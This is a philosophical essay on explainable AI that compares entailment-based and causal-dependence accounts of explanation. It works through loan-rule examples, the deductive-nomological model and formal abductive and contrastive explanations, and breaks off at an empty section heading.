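# Whether explanations of AI decisions must track causal dependence or only logical entailment

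## What is being explained when a model's output is explained

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to explain why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. In a standard example, a bank's model refuses someone a loan, and the applicant asks why. One answer is a proof that the refusal follows by arithmetic from the applicant's details and the model's weights (the numbers that training settled on). Another answer is that the applicant would have got the loan with a higher income. Both answers can be true of the same refusal, and the second identifies something the refusal depended on. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists disagree about whether the proof is already an explanation or whether an explanation must identify this kind of dependence.

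A case very like this reached the European Union's highest court. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the assessment company owed her at least four things: the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy the law, but that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result. The judges favoured this answer, which names a change, because they wanted an explanation that was "sufficiently concise and intelligible". They did not hold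 that a derivation fails to explain, and their reasoning leaves room for a formula short enough for the customer to follow. What the assessment company had actually told her was inadequate on any view, because according to the Vienna court it showed her with very good credit standing, and so neither implied the refusal nor identified what the refusal depended on.

### Two theses

The entailment thesis holds that true statements about a model and its input explain an output if they entail it, meaning that the statements cannot all be true while the output is different. The dependence thesis holds that an explanation must cite something on which the output causally depends, meaning something that would change the output if we intervened to change it. The first thesis gives a sufficient condition for an explanation and the second gives a necessary one, so they conflict only when a sound deduction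 relies on facts on which the output does not depend, and many deductions satisfy both.

Few people defend either thesis in its bare form. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, comes close to the dependence thesis, arguing that the questions people put to explainable AI are all causal questions. Karimi lists six of them and proves that the true causal model of a system is both sufficient and necessary for answering all six. The proof depends heavily on its definitions, which count an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches what the true causal model predicts. Karimi also assumes that the six questions together can distinguish any two causal models. Karimi defends the result as an ideal to aim at, but a believer in the entailment thesis would reject the definition of a good answer, so the theorem would not persuade them.

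The closest thing to a defence of the view that logical entailment is enough comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers who hold a network's weights know it completely at the lowest level, can compute its output for any input and can repeat every experiment exactly, yet still do not understand it. If deduction were all there is to explanation, nothing would remain to explain. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), calls the full record of a network's computation on an input a "straightforward explanation". It accepts this record as a valid explanation but not a good one, partly because the record supplies no general laws. It also classes the record as causal-mechanistic, meaning a step-by-step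 account of how the output came about. So Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept the record as a description of a process, which does not commit them to accepting every deduction as an explanation.

### Two small loan rules

Mathematically, a trained model is a function *f*. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the input as a list of features, **x** = [*x*₁, …, *x*_d], and the output as *f*(**x**). Real models have thousands or billions of weights, but two functions that can each be described in one sentence are enough to distinguish the theses.

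Rules A and B both take an applicant's education, income and savings as inputs, each either high or low. Rule A approves the applicant if income is high and refuses otherwise. Rule B approves if income or savings is high and refuses otherwise. Education doesn't affect the decision under either rule, even though it is an input to both.

| Income | Savings | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | approve | approve |
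| high | low | approve | approve |
| low | high | refuse | approve |
| low | low | refuse | refuse |

If an applicant's three features are all high, Rule A's approval follows from the high income, and lowering the income would reverse it. Rule B's approval also follows from the high income, but lowering the income alone would not reverse it, because the savings would still secure approval. The explanation "approved because income was high" therefore satisfies the entailment thesis under both rules, but under Rule B it does not satisfy the dependence thesis, at least on the simplest reading of "depends".

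Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum and what someone cites to explain it the explanans. Here the explanandum is the approval, and the explanans might be the high income. The terms also apply to larger models. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, gives the example of an image classifier's verdict as the explanandum and a heat map of the important parts of the image as the explanans. In our example, two statements are enough to entail the approval: "Rule A approves everyone with a high income" and "this applicant has a high income". This argument has the form of what philosophers of science call the deductive-nomological (DN) model, in which, as *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) summarises it, the explanandum follows deductively from general laws and the conditions of the particular case.

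### Causal models and interventions

Causal dependence takes longer to define. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that specifies which other variables determine its value and how. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, follows the standard practice of separating out exogenous variables, which represent background conditions and noise and whose causes lie outside the model. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the equation for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves every other equation unchanged. *X* then no longer depends on its usual causes but still affects other variables as before.

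Suppose that in the world where the bank operates, education influences income. Half of all applicants have high education, and income matches education in 90% of cases, at either level of education. Education and income are then equally good evidence for each other, although income depends on education and not the reverse. Of all applicants, 45% have both high education and high income, and another 5% have high income with low education, so 0.45 / 0.50 = 90% of those with high incomes have high education. If every applicant is instead given a high income, do(income = high), the share with high education stays at 50%, because the equation for education does not include income. Intervening on education does change income, since do(education = high) gives 90% of applicants a high income and do(education = low) gives 10% of them one.

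### Three different questions

The question "Why was this applicant approved?" is ambiguous even before one chooses a theory of explanation. It can mean why the model returned this output for this input, why an outcome occurs in the world (for instance, why people with this history tend to get loans, or to repay them), or why training produced a model that behaves this way. A correct answer to one of these questions can be false as an answer to another.

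Under Rule A, the model's decision doesn't depend on the education field. Changing that field from high to low on an approved application, with the other fields left alone, doesn't affect the approval. But educating people raises the approval rate from 10% to 90%, because it also raises their incomes, which editing the education field doesn't do.

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, call these M-type and W-type questions, for model and world, and give a medical example. A model predicts that someone has a 15% chance of a stroke within five years, based on age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single input, returns a feature attribution, a list of numbers said to give each feature's contribution: −0.3 for age, +0.2 for profession, +0.2 for exercise and −0.1 for body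 mass. Tull and colleagues stipulate that the 15% is exactly right for people with these features. The scores could describe the model well and still be a poor basis for planning a healthier life, because someone who changes profession may also start to exercise differently, and the model may rely on a correlation with no causal link behind it.

The opposite error is also possible, where a feature determines the model's output but has no effect in the world. Beckers imagines a lending system that approves a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit, and customers whose savings pass 1,000,000 rent a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan, and a model trained on the bank's records might learn that a box guarantees approval whatever the other features are. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and no initial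 deposit has savings of 9,000 and a total of 75,000, so the system refuses the loan. Changing the box field in the learned model's input would flip its prediction to approval, but the system would still refuse the loan if the applicant actually rented a box. Having a box implies approval, given how customers come to have them, but renting one does not cause it.

Loans are a tricky example because the bank's model is itself part of the world. Tull and colleagues discuss an applicant whom the bank tells that a salary £5,000 higher and two pets would have secured the loan. This is correct by definition as an account of who gets loans, because the model decides that, but it does not explain who repays them. Buying two pets does not make an applicant a safer borrower. The explanation may mislead even as advice on getting the loan, because an applicant who tries to raise their salary may change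 other features along the way and submit a different application from the one the bank described.

People confuse these questions in published research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), an analysis of business studies, describes researchers who compute how a model's prediction varies with a feature and then write as if they had found how the outcome itself varies, usually without stating that they have made this step. Yet the glossary of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that "explanation" in explainable AI generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

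Beckers treats feature attributions as measures of association, which are good enough when someone wants to know about the model, and holds that causal explanation becomes necessary when someone wants to act. Tull and colleagues reply that many of these methods already probe the model's own causal structure, often by changing inputs and observing the output. For them, the important question is whether that structure corresponds to the structure of the world. Their distinction seems better. Saying that Rule A ignores education is already a claim about what would happen if education changed, and it is a claim about the model alone. Showing that an attribution is false of the world therefore does not show that it fails to explain the model.

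Karimi similarly sorts questions by target. "Why are most successful applicants male?" concerns the causal model of the world, questions about architecture and weights concern the causal model of the network, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" concerns a single decision. But answering the loan question requires both the network's causal model, to find out which applications would succeed, and the world's, to find out which of those the applicant could bring about. None of Karimi's six questions is about why training produced the model it did.

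Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, consider that omission typical of the field. They accept that asking why a model did something on a given input is useful for product assurance and legal compliance, but they think a science of AI should explain why the model developed the behaviour at all. The underlying difficulty, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

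Rule A also illustrates this. Suppose human loan officers used to approve exactly the applicants with high education, and the bank trained its model on their decisions using records in which the education field was blank. Income matches the officers' decisions nine times in ten, so training produces Rule A, which relies on income. Education is then part of any explanation of why the bank has this rule, but not of why the rule approved a particular applicant.

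Both theses apply to training as well as to single outputs. If the data, random seed and arithmetic are fixed, a training run is also a computation, and a complete log of it entails the final weights. Biderman and colleagues want explanations that a log does not directly provide. They cite experiments by Qin and colleagues, who trained models on data of varying syntactic complexity and found that the make-up of the data decided whether a model learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts. Such explanations still depend on what the researcher holds constant. Asking which training examples would matter if the bank reshuffled its data and trained again is different from asking how each example affected the model this particular run produced, and Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two questions.

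## Explanation as deduction from a model's weights and inputs

In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the standard version of the idea that to explain a fact is to deduce it. Wesley Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, lists their four conditions on a deductive-nomological (DN) explanation. The statement of the fact to be explained (the explanandum) must follow deductively from the statements that explain it (the explanans). The explanans must contain at least one general law that the deduction needs. It must also have empirical content, so pure mathematics is not enough. Every sentence in the explanans must be true.

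Requiring the deduction to need a law rules out trivial derivations. "The soap bubbles grew and then shrank" entails "the soap bubbles grew", but as Hempel points out in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the longer sentence doesn't explain why they grew. The explanation is that hot glasses, upside down on a wet plate, warmed the air trapped inside them, and the gas laws imply that air expands as it warms. Hempel thought this explained the growth because it showed that it "was to be expected", which he thought was how an explanation lets us understand something.

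A law also has to be more than a true generalisation. Even if every member of a school board is bald, membership does not explain why any of them is bald. One difference is that laws support claims about what would have happened. Heating a gas at constant pressure would have expanded it, but electing a man to the board would not have made him bald. "Rule A approves everyone with a high income" passes this test, because the rule would have approved the applicants it refused if their incomes had been high. It fails a stricter test from Hempel and Oppenheim, who required that fundamental laws not mention particular objects, such as one bank's classifier. Kepler's laws also fail that test because they refer to our solar system, but Hempel and Oppenheim accepted them as derived laws. Philosophers still disagree about whether generalisations this narrow are laws, but a defender of deduction can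 reasonably call a classifier's rule law-like.

### A mammogram classifier

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that neural networks already have DN explanations. Their example is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to grade the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. The network is a ResNet-18, with 17 convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch, and one fully connected layer. The researchers trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,977. Its classifications matched expert assessments on 77% of the test images when there were four density categories, and on 87% when there were two, dense and non-dense.

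To explain why the network put an image in a category, Erasmus and colleagues would list the architecture, every connection, every weight and the numbers that encode the image. The category follows by arithmetic from these facts and the rule that the network assigns each image to its most probable class. The weights and the rule are the law-like premises, and the image's numbers are the particular conditions.

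Their sketch also includes the network's output value among the premises. This is a mistake by the DN model's own standards, because the category then follows from the output value and the most-probable-class rule alone, without the weights. Leaving out the output value fixes the mistake.

Erasmus and colleagues are arguing against a common belief that accurate models must be complex and that complex models are less explainable. They hold that adding complexity never makes anything less explainable. Suppose a fact follows from a law and some observations. If we replace the law with a hundred others that together entail it, the fact still follows. The new deduction may be much harder to follow, but it meets the same conditions as the old one. They argue similarly for three other accounts of explanation, including the causal-mechanical account, on which we explain an event by tracing the physical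 processes and interactions that led to it. (The philosopher Yunus Prasetya has replied that they omit a fifth account, on which explaining means unifying many facts under few patterns, and that complexity does count against an explanation there.)

In their view, complexity reduces understanding rather than explanation. They use "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that people understand better, and they think many calls for explainable AI are really calls for this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly accept the full record of a network's computation as a valid explanation but not a good one. Hempel tied explanation and understanding more closely together. On his view, someone who checked every multiplication in the mammogram derivation would understand why the network chose the category, because they would see that it had to. That seems wrong, since they might have no idea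 what in the image mattered, and Erasmus and colleagues are right to separate explaining from understanding.

Their argument about complexity shows that if a short deduction explains something, a longer version does too, but it doesn't establish that the short one explains it. For deductions, the argument relies on what Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, calls a weakening principle: if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when we add more. This principle doesn't hold for explanations that only make an outcome probable. In Hempel's main example of this kind, penicillin explains why John Jones recovered from a streptococcus infection quickly, because most patients who take it recover quickly. If we add that his strain resists penicillin, a quick recovery becomes improbable. Erasmus and colleagues would say the explanation has become less successful, whereas Hempel,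 who required a high probability, would no longer count it as an explanation.

### Premises that make no difference

Someone casts a spell on table salt, which then dissolves in water. We can deduce that it dissolves because all hexed salt dissolves in water and this salt was hexed. The argument satisfies the deductive-nomological (DN) conditions for an explanation, but the spell did not cause the salt to dissolve. Salmon pairs this case with one in which a man takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant.

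The two loan rules allow similar deductions. "Rule A approves everyone with high education and a high income" is true, and it entails the approval of an applicant who has both, although Rule A ignores education. We can detect that education is irrelevant only by noticing that a broader law, about everyone with a high income, is also true. Checking for unused premises would not reveal this, because the law as stated covers only highly educated people, so the deduction needs the premise about education.

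Unlike the spell, the pills do affect whether some people become pregnant. Savings play a similar role in Rule B, which approves anyone with high income or high savings. The rule approves everyone with high income and low savings, so we can deduce that it approves a particular applicant "because her income was high and her savings were low". Her savings make no difference to the outcome, although savings do decide it for people with low incomes.

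Erasmus and colleagues reply that adding irrelevant premises to a good explanation makes it worse but doesn't defeat it. They agree that the deduction would fail if its law were "all and only hexed salt dissolves", since that law is false. Neither point covers the troublesome version, whose only law is "all hexed salt dissolves". That law is true, and it replaces the good explanation instead of adding to it. They would presumably call the result a bad explanation, since they accept that their view admits many bad explanations. This is consistent, but it means that citing the spell still explains why the salt dissolved. Salmon took the opposite view, that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*).

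They also say that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in the way that magic is. But much of it is probably irrelevant to any one output. If we write Rule A as a network, education gets a weight of zero, and a full list of premises includes both the applicant's education and that zero. A mammogram derivation likewise includes every pixel of the dark background. Many of those pixels could probably change without changing the category, but the list may not contain a zero that shows this.

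A purely logical account can avoid this problem without mentioning causes, for example by requiring a smallest set of features that still guarantees the output. Under Rule A, this requirement removes education and leaves income.

### Correlated features

A sharp fall in a barometer's reading lets us predict a storm. If we assume a strict law that storms follow such falls, we can deduce the storm from the reading. But the reading does not explain the storm, because low atmospheric pressure causes both.

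Suppose that everyone with a high income, and nobody else, is in a higher tax band. The loan form has a field for the tax band, but Rule A doesn't use it. Given how the tax system works, Rule A still approves everyone in the higher band, so an applicant's approval follows from her tax band. But changing the tax field alone would not change the decision. Citing fewer features doesn't solve this problem, because the explanation already cites only one. Beckers' safety deposit box example has the same structure, because savings lead both to renting a box and to getting a loan.

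Erasmus and colleagues can avoid this case if they allow only premises about the model and its input. Rule A's formula and a tax band do not entail approval without a further premise about how tax bands relate to incomes. The barometer example is a bigger problem for anyone who explains a model from records of its decisions. They are like the sailors Salmon describes, who could predict the tides from the moon long before Newton but could not explain them.

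Hempel discussed a medical version. Koplik spots, small white spots in the mouth, appear early in measles, so we can predict a fever from them, but we would not say that a patient had a fever because of them. Hempel suggested that we may be reluctant because we doubt that measles always follows the spots. Perhaps injecting a little of the virus into the cheek would produce the spots without the full disease. In that case, no law would connect the spots to the disease, and they could not provide a DN explanation of the fever.

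This is a good reply, but it relies on an imagined intervention. Hempel asks what would happen if someone produced the spots in an unusual way, and a supporter of the dependence thesis would use the same test to find out whether spots cause fever. The tax-band generalisation also fails this test, because Rule A would refuse a low earner whom a clerk had mistakenly put in the higher band.

### Deductions that run backwards

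When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow on flat ground. We can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines. We can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, using the same angle and law. Both deductions satisfy the DN conditions, but few people think the shadow explains the height of the pole, which is an example of what philosophers call explanatory asymmetry.

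Consider a credit model that computes

score = 3 × income + 2 × savings.

Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula 3 × income + 2 × savings. An applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 3 gets a score of 12 + 6 = 18. We can also deduce her income from her score and savings, since (18 − 6) / 3 = 4. Both deductions have true premises and need the formula, but the bank's score is not the reason she has that income.

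Nobody uses a credit model to explain incomes, but the same reversal can occur between two steps inside a model, where people do ask for explanations. Suppose the system then sets an interest rate, in per cent, equal to 10 minus a third of the score, which gives 4%. An engineer who finds a score of 18 in a log and asks where it came from could receive a valid deduction from the interest rate, 3 × (10 − 4) = 18, even though the system computed the score first.

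Not every model lets us deduce the input from the output. Many different mammograms fall into the same category, so we cannot recover the image from the category. But when a model can be inverted, we still need a reason to count only the forward deduction as an explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues mention asymmetry as a standard objection to the DN model, but neither of their replies answers it. Their reply about irrelevant premises does not apply, because the backward deduction has none. If we leave out the score, the savings or the formula, we can no longer deduce the income.

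Their other reply concerns James Woodward's account, on which an explanation shows how the outcome would change under interventions. They grant that this account may help with some questions, but object that it requires explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", and they don't think such virtues should determine whether something is explainable. But changing the applicant's income and rerunning the model changes the score, while overwriting the stored score leaves the income at 4. This direction of dependence is the same whoever is asking and however satisfied they are with the answer, so it isn't a virtue of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes accounts that are pragmatic because they connect explanation to a useful goal from those on which explanation depends on the audience. Woodward's and Hempel's accounts are pragmatic only in the first sense, since they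 connect explanation to control and prediction respectively.

Erasmus and colleagues could give a better reply using the causal-mechanical account, which they also accept. Signals in a network travel from the input to the output, so no process leads from the score back to the income. But then the causal process makes the forward deduction explanatory, and satisfying the DN conditions is not enough.

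Hempel discussed asymmetry using a pendulum 100 centimetres long, which takes about two seconds to complete a full swing. The period is 2π√(*l*/*g*), where *l* is the length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so we can calculate the period from the length or the length from the period. People more readily accept that the length explains the period than the reverse. Hempel thought this might be because we can change the length at will and so control the period, but he found this reasoning questionable, since we can also change the period at will, by changing the length. He concluded that common sense gives no clear grounds for deciding which deductions of this kind count as explanations.

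But we can change the period without changing the length. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same 100-centimetre pendulum would have a period of about five seconds. Hempel's argument excludes this case because it assumes the pendulum's location is fixed. Similarly, overwriting the credit score doesn't change the income.

Hempel's reply about measles does not help here either. He could reject the measles deduction by doubting its law, but the forward and backward deductions about the credit score use the same law, so any doubt about it counts equally against both.

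Hempel could have required the explaining facts to come before the fact they explain. This would rule out deducing the score from the interest rate. It would also rule out one of Salmon's examples, the deduction of an eclipse from the later positions of the sun, earth and moon. But Hempel considered explanations by later events and saw no clear reason to exclude them. The requirement would also not be enough, because a barometer's fall comes before the storm but doesn't explain it.

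Sylvain Bromberger, who devised the flagpole example, tried to derive the direction of explanation from the form of the laws. He proposed that we ask why something is so when it departs from a general rule, and that the answer identifies the exception. Among applications with savings of 3, none has a score of 18 unless its income is 4. The reverse, that none has an income of 4 unless its score is 18, is false, because an application that the bank has not yet scored can list an income of 4. On this account, then, the income can explain the score but not the other way round. But this depends on some applications being unscored. If the bank scored every application the moment it arrived, both generalisations would be true, and the score would still not explain the income. Salmon reports that Paul Teller showed in a 1974 critique that Bromberger's theory fails even for the cases it was meant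 to cover.

### Direction from context

Bas van Fraassen proposed that the direction of explanation comes from the context of the request. On his account, an explanation answers a why-question, and the context determines the alternatives the questioner has in mind and the kind of information that counts as relevant. He tells a story about a tower whose builder chose its height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length. In that context, he suggests, the shadow's length explains the tower's height.

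We can tell the same story about the credit model. A client with savings of 3 needs a score of 18, so a broker who knows the formula tells him to enter an income of 4. "Because that gives a score of 18" is a natural answer to why the income on the form is 4. But van Fraassen's critics replied that the desire for a shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the tower's height, and this also seems right about the broker. The income on the form would still be 4 if the bank's computer crashed before producing a score. The story adds the broker's plan as a cause of that income, but it doesn't make the income depend on the score.

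Context helps settle what someone is asking. "Why did the bank refuse her?" might mean why it refused her instead of approving her, or why it refused her and not her neighbour. Hempel could accept this, because people with different interests can ask for explanations of different facts. Van Fraassen makes the stronger claim that even after we have fully specified the fact to be explained, whether something explains it can depend on the context.

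Salmon and Philip Kitcher objected that this allows almost anything to count as an explanation. If nothing limits which relations are relevant, someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can exclude this by allowing only relations that current science accepts. But Kitcher and Salmon argue that any constraint strong enough to exclude such cases would commit him to the view that theories can have an objective explanatory virtue beyond fitting what we observe, which he denies. Without such a constraint, a bank could cite any true fact about an applicant as the explanation for refusing her.

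## Minimal sets of features that guarantee an output

Logicians have developed a version of explanation by deduction that removes irrelevant premises. They treat the whole classifier as the only law and ask which of an input's feature values are enough to guarantee the classifier's output. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) equates explanations with minimal sets of such values, a position close to the entailment thesis.

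Suppose a classifier *f* gives the output *c* for an input **v**. A set of features *S* guarantees this output if every input that has the same values as **v** on *S* also gets *c*:

∀**x**: (*xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* ∈ *S*) → *f*(**x**) = *c*

An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the output, but no longer guarantees it if we remove any one of them. It is not always the smallest such set. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call an abductive explanation a sufficient reason in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, and *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) mentions both names.

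A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features *T* such that changing only the features in *T* can change the output:

∃**x**: (*xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* ∉ *T*) and *f*(**x**) ≠ *c*

According to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026), an abductive explanation answers why the classifier chose this class, and a contrastive one answers why it didn't choose another.

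Rule B approves anyone with high income or high savings. If an applicant's education, income and savings are all high, fixing her income guarantees approval whatever her other two features are, so {income} is an abductive explanation. So is {savings}. The pair {income, savings} also guarantees approval, but it isn't minimal. To get a refusal we have to lower both income and savings, so {income, savings} is the only contrastive explanation. For an applicant whose features are all low, {income, savings} is the only abductive explanation of the refusal, and {income} and {savings} are the contrastive explanations.

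| Rule and applicant | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A, all features high | {income} | {income} |
| Rule B, all features high | {income} and {savings} | {income, savings} |
| Rule B, all features low | {income, savings} | {income} and {savings} |

The reversal is an instance of a general theorem. One set "hits" another if they share at least one member. The abductive explanations of an output are exactly the minimal sets that hit all its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The proof has two cases. If a set of features *S* doesn't guarantee the output, we can change the output by changing only features outside *S*, so some contrastive explanation lies entirely outside *S*. If *S* does guarantee the output, no contrastive explanation lies entirely outside *S*, so *S* hits them all.

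Any feature in an abductive explanation therefore also belongs to some contrastive one. Under Rule B, "approved because income was high" failed the simplest test of dependence, but income passes a weaker one, since it decides the outcome when savings are low. Every feature in an abductive explanation passes this weaker test. If we drop the feature, the rest no longer guarantee the output, so some input shares their values but gets a different output. Giving that input the dropped feature's original value restores the original output, so changing that feature alone changes the result. Minimal entailment over all inputs therefore involves some dependence, and Fionda and colleagues prove that in one temporal logic, contrastive explanations coincide with causes under an existing definition.

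### What minimality removes

The DN model could not exclude the law "Rule A approves everyone with high education and a high income". The logicians avoid this problem by always using the complete classifier as the law and asking only which feature values must be held fixed. Rule A still approves our applicant when her education varies, so her education is not part of the explanation. "Her income was high and her savings were low" fails in the same way as an explanation of an approval under Rule B. The hexed salt explanation would also fail, given a complete rule for when salt dissolves, because unhexed salt dissolves just as well.

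The definitions also rule out explaining an income by deducing it from a credit score, but only because they stipulate that every explanation must use input features to explain the output. The direction of explanation therefore depends on which column someone labels "input" and which "output".

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) write in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* that minimality identifies "the inputs the model actually relies on". This is right for Rules A and B, as long as every combination of features is allowed.

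### How a solver proves a guarantee

A guarantee covers every input, and most models have far too many inputs to try one by one, so a solver looks for a counterexample instead. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) describe this method for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. They translate the model into logical formulas, then add the fixed feature values and the statement that the output is different. If no assignment of values makes all of this true at once, no counterexample exists and the fixed features guarantee the output.

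One of their example trees gives a score of −2 to people under 25 and 3 to people aged 25 to 29. From 30 upwards, it gives −1 to those with an income of at least 50,000 and 1 to everyone else. Suppose this tree were the whole model and it approved any score of zero or more. A 27-year-old with an income of 40,000 scores 3. If we free her age and keep her income fixed, the solver finds a counterexample, since a 20-year-old would score −2, so her age has to stay in the explanation. If we keep her age fixed and free her income, there is no counterexample, because every 27-year-old scores 3. The abductive explanation is therefore {age}.

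One pass through the features is enough to find a minimal set. Marques-Silva (2023) explains in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* that fixing more features never destroys a guarantee, so if we can't drop a feature early in the process, we can't drop it later. With 20 features, we need 20 checks instead of a search through about a million subsets. But the order of the checks can change which explanation we get. For our applicant under Rule B, a program that tries to drop income first returns {savings}, and one that tries to drop savings first returns {income}.

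The difficulty lies in the individual checks. These are easy for a linear model, because the worst case can be found by setting each free feature to the value that most favours a rival class. Cavalcante and Rocha use this approach for a model that classifies documents by their own words and those of linked documents. Their guarantee covers only deleting words, so adding new words might still change the class.

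For neural networks, the worst-case time for a single check grows exponentially with network size. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, save time by merging neurons that behave alike. They construct the smaller network so that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original, and they split the merged neurons when the check fails. This cut the average time for an explanation from 208 to 122 seconds on images of handwritten digits, and from six and a half hours to just under three on traffic signs.

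In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested networks with up to about 230,000 activation units and 17 million weights, which is still tiny compared with a language model. On three images of digits, the standard method took about four hours per image and returned an average of 452 pixels out of 784. Each of these pixels was included only because its check hit the 60-second time limit, so the solver had not shown that any of them was needed. When the solver runs out of time, an explanation may therefore keep the irrelevant premises that minimality was supposed to remove.

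De Palma and colleagues respond by separating the pixels for which the solver finds a counterexample from those it leaves undecided, and by letting the undecided pixels vary in later checks. This took about 74 minutes per image. It found an average of 207 pixels that could change the class when varied along with the pixels already allowed to vary, and left another 249 undecided.

The guarantees in these image results are also weaker than the definition requires. Both groups let the free pixels vary only within a small range around their actual values, which De Palma and colleagues set at a quarter of the black-to-white scale for the digits. The output is not guaranteed if those pixels change to values outside that range.

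### Why the defenders want a guarantee

If a bank tells a customer that her high income was sufficient for approval, and then refuses someone else with the same income, its explanation was false. Marques-Silva mainly objects to the popular explanation methods because they leave people open to errors like this. Many of these methods sample the model's behaviour instead of analysing the model, and he reports that the feature sets they return are insufficient for the prediction in the vast majority of cases. He also argues that Shapley values can rank features wrongly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, repeat the charge that such methods "lack rigor and can mislead human decision-makers".

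Bassan and colleagues tested whether the sets produced by two sampling methods, Anchors and SIS, were sufficient, using 100 images from each of three collections. On handwritten digits, 25% of the sets from Anchors and 22% of those from SIS were sufficient. The figures were 17% and 6% on traffic signs, and 3% and 0% on small photographs. The test is severe, because a single counterexample anywhere in the permitted range counts as failure, and Anchors aims only for sets that nearly always preserve the output. A set could fail the test and still be a good guide to the images people meet in practice. Anchors also took about a second or less per image. Still, someone who reads "these pixels are sufficient" as a strict claim would usually be wrong.

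Darwiche and Hirth show that the reasons behind an unbiased decision sometimes prove that the classifier itself is biased. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a high income, and also approves men with high savings. It approves a man who has both, and this decision is unbiased because the bank would have approved a woman with the same finances. But {male, high savings} is one of the decision's abductive explanations. Because this set is minimal, high savings alone do not guarantee approval, so the bank would refuse some women with high savings. A list of importance scores for the man's application would not prove this.

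Darwiche and Hirth say they aim to give insight into what "caused" decisions, although their definitions use only logic. The word "caused" seems fair in this example, because the bank would treat some women differently.

A guarantee about the class leaves out how confident the model is. Chagas and colleagues found that abductive explanations often cover cases in which the model is much less confident than in the one being explained. They propose guaranteeing a minimum confidence as well, which made the explanations only slightly longer. The omission limits what the method has offered so far, but it doesn't count against explaining decisions by guarantees.

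### When one feature implies another

So far, every combination of features has counted as a possible input. Now suppose that everyone with high education has a high income. If a guarantee has to hold only for possible applicants, {education} guarantees approval under Rule A, because applicants with high education all have high incomes and Rule A approves them. The set is also minimal, because the empty set would cover all applicants, including those Rule A refuses. {education} is therefore an abductive explanation of an approval, even though Rule A ignores education. An inspector who used Darwiche and Hirth's method in this setting could wrongly conclude that a bank's model relies on a protected feature that it never uses.

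In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs to get shorter reasons. They count a set of features as sufficient if every possible input with those values gets the same output. In their example, a company's classifier shortlists a graduate who took Probability and Artificial Intelligence but not Logic. Without constraints, the only sufficient reason cites all three facts. But the university makes Probability a prerequisite for Artificial Intelligence, so with that constraint, "took Artificial Intelligence and not Logic" is enough. This shorter reason leaves out Probability, even though the classifier uses it. The classifier would have rejected the same record without Probability, but no student has such a record.

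This is harmless in some cases. Gorji and Rubin also trained a decision tree on 6,945 patients with head injuries. For one patient, the tree's decision relied partly on her not being in either of two age groups, and the constrained definition allows the reason to cite the age group she was in instead. Being in one group means not being in the others, so nobody would mistake this for a different cause. Education and income, however, are separate facts about a person, and one can change without the other.

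Gorji and Rubin require that reasons not depend on what the classifier does with impossible inputs. Under the constraint, Rule A agrees on every possible applicant with a rule that approves anyone who has high education or a high income. The two rules must therefore get the same reasons, even though only the second uses education. If the constraint runs both ways, so that education and income always match, even a rule that uses only education must get the same reasons as Rule A. Under any definition that meets this requirement, income can't be preferred on the grounds that Rule A uses it.

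### What coverage repairs

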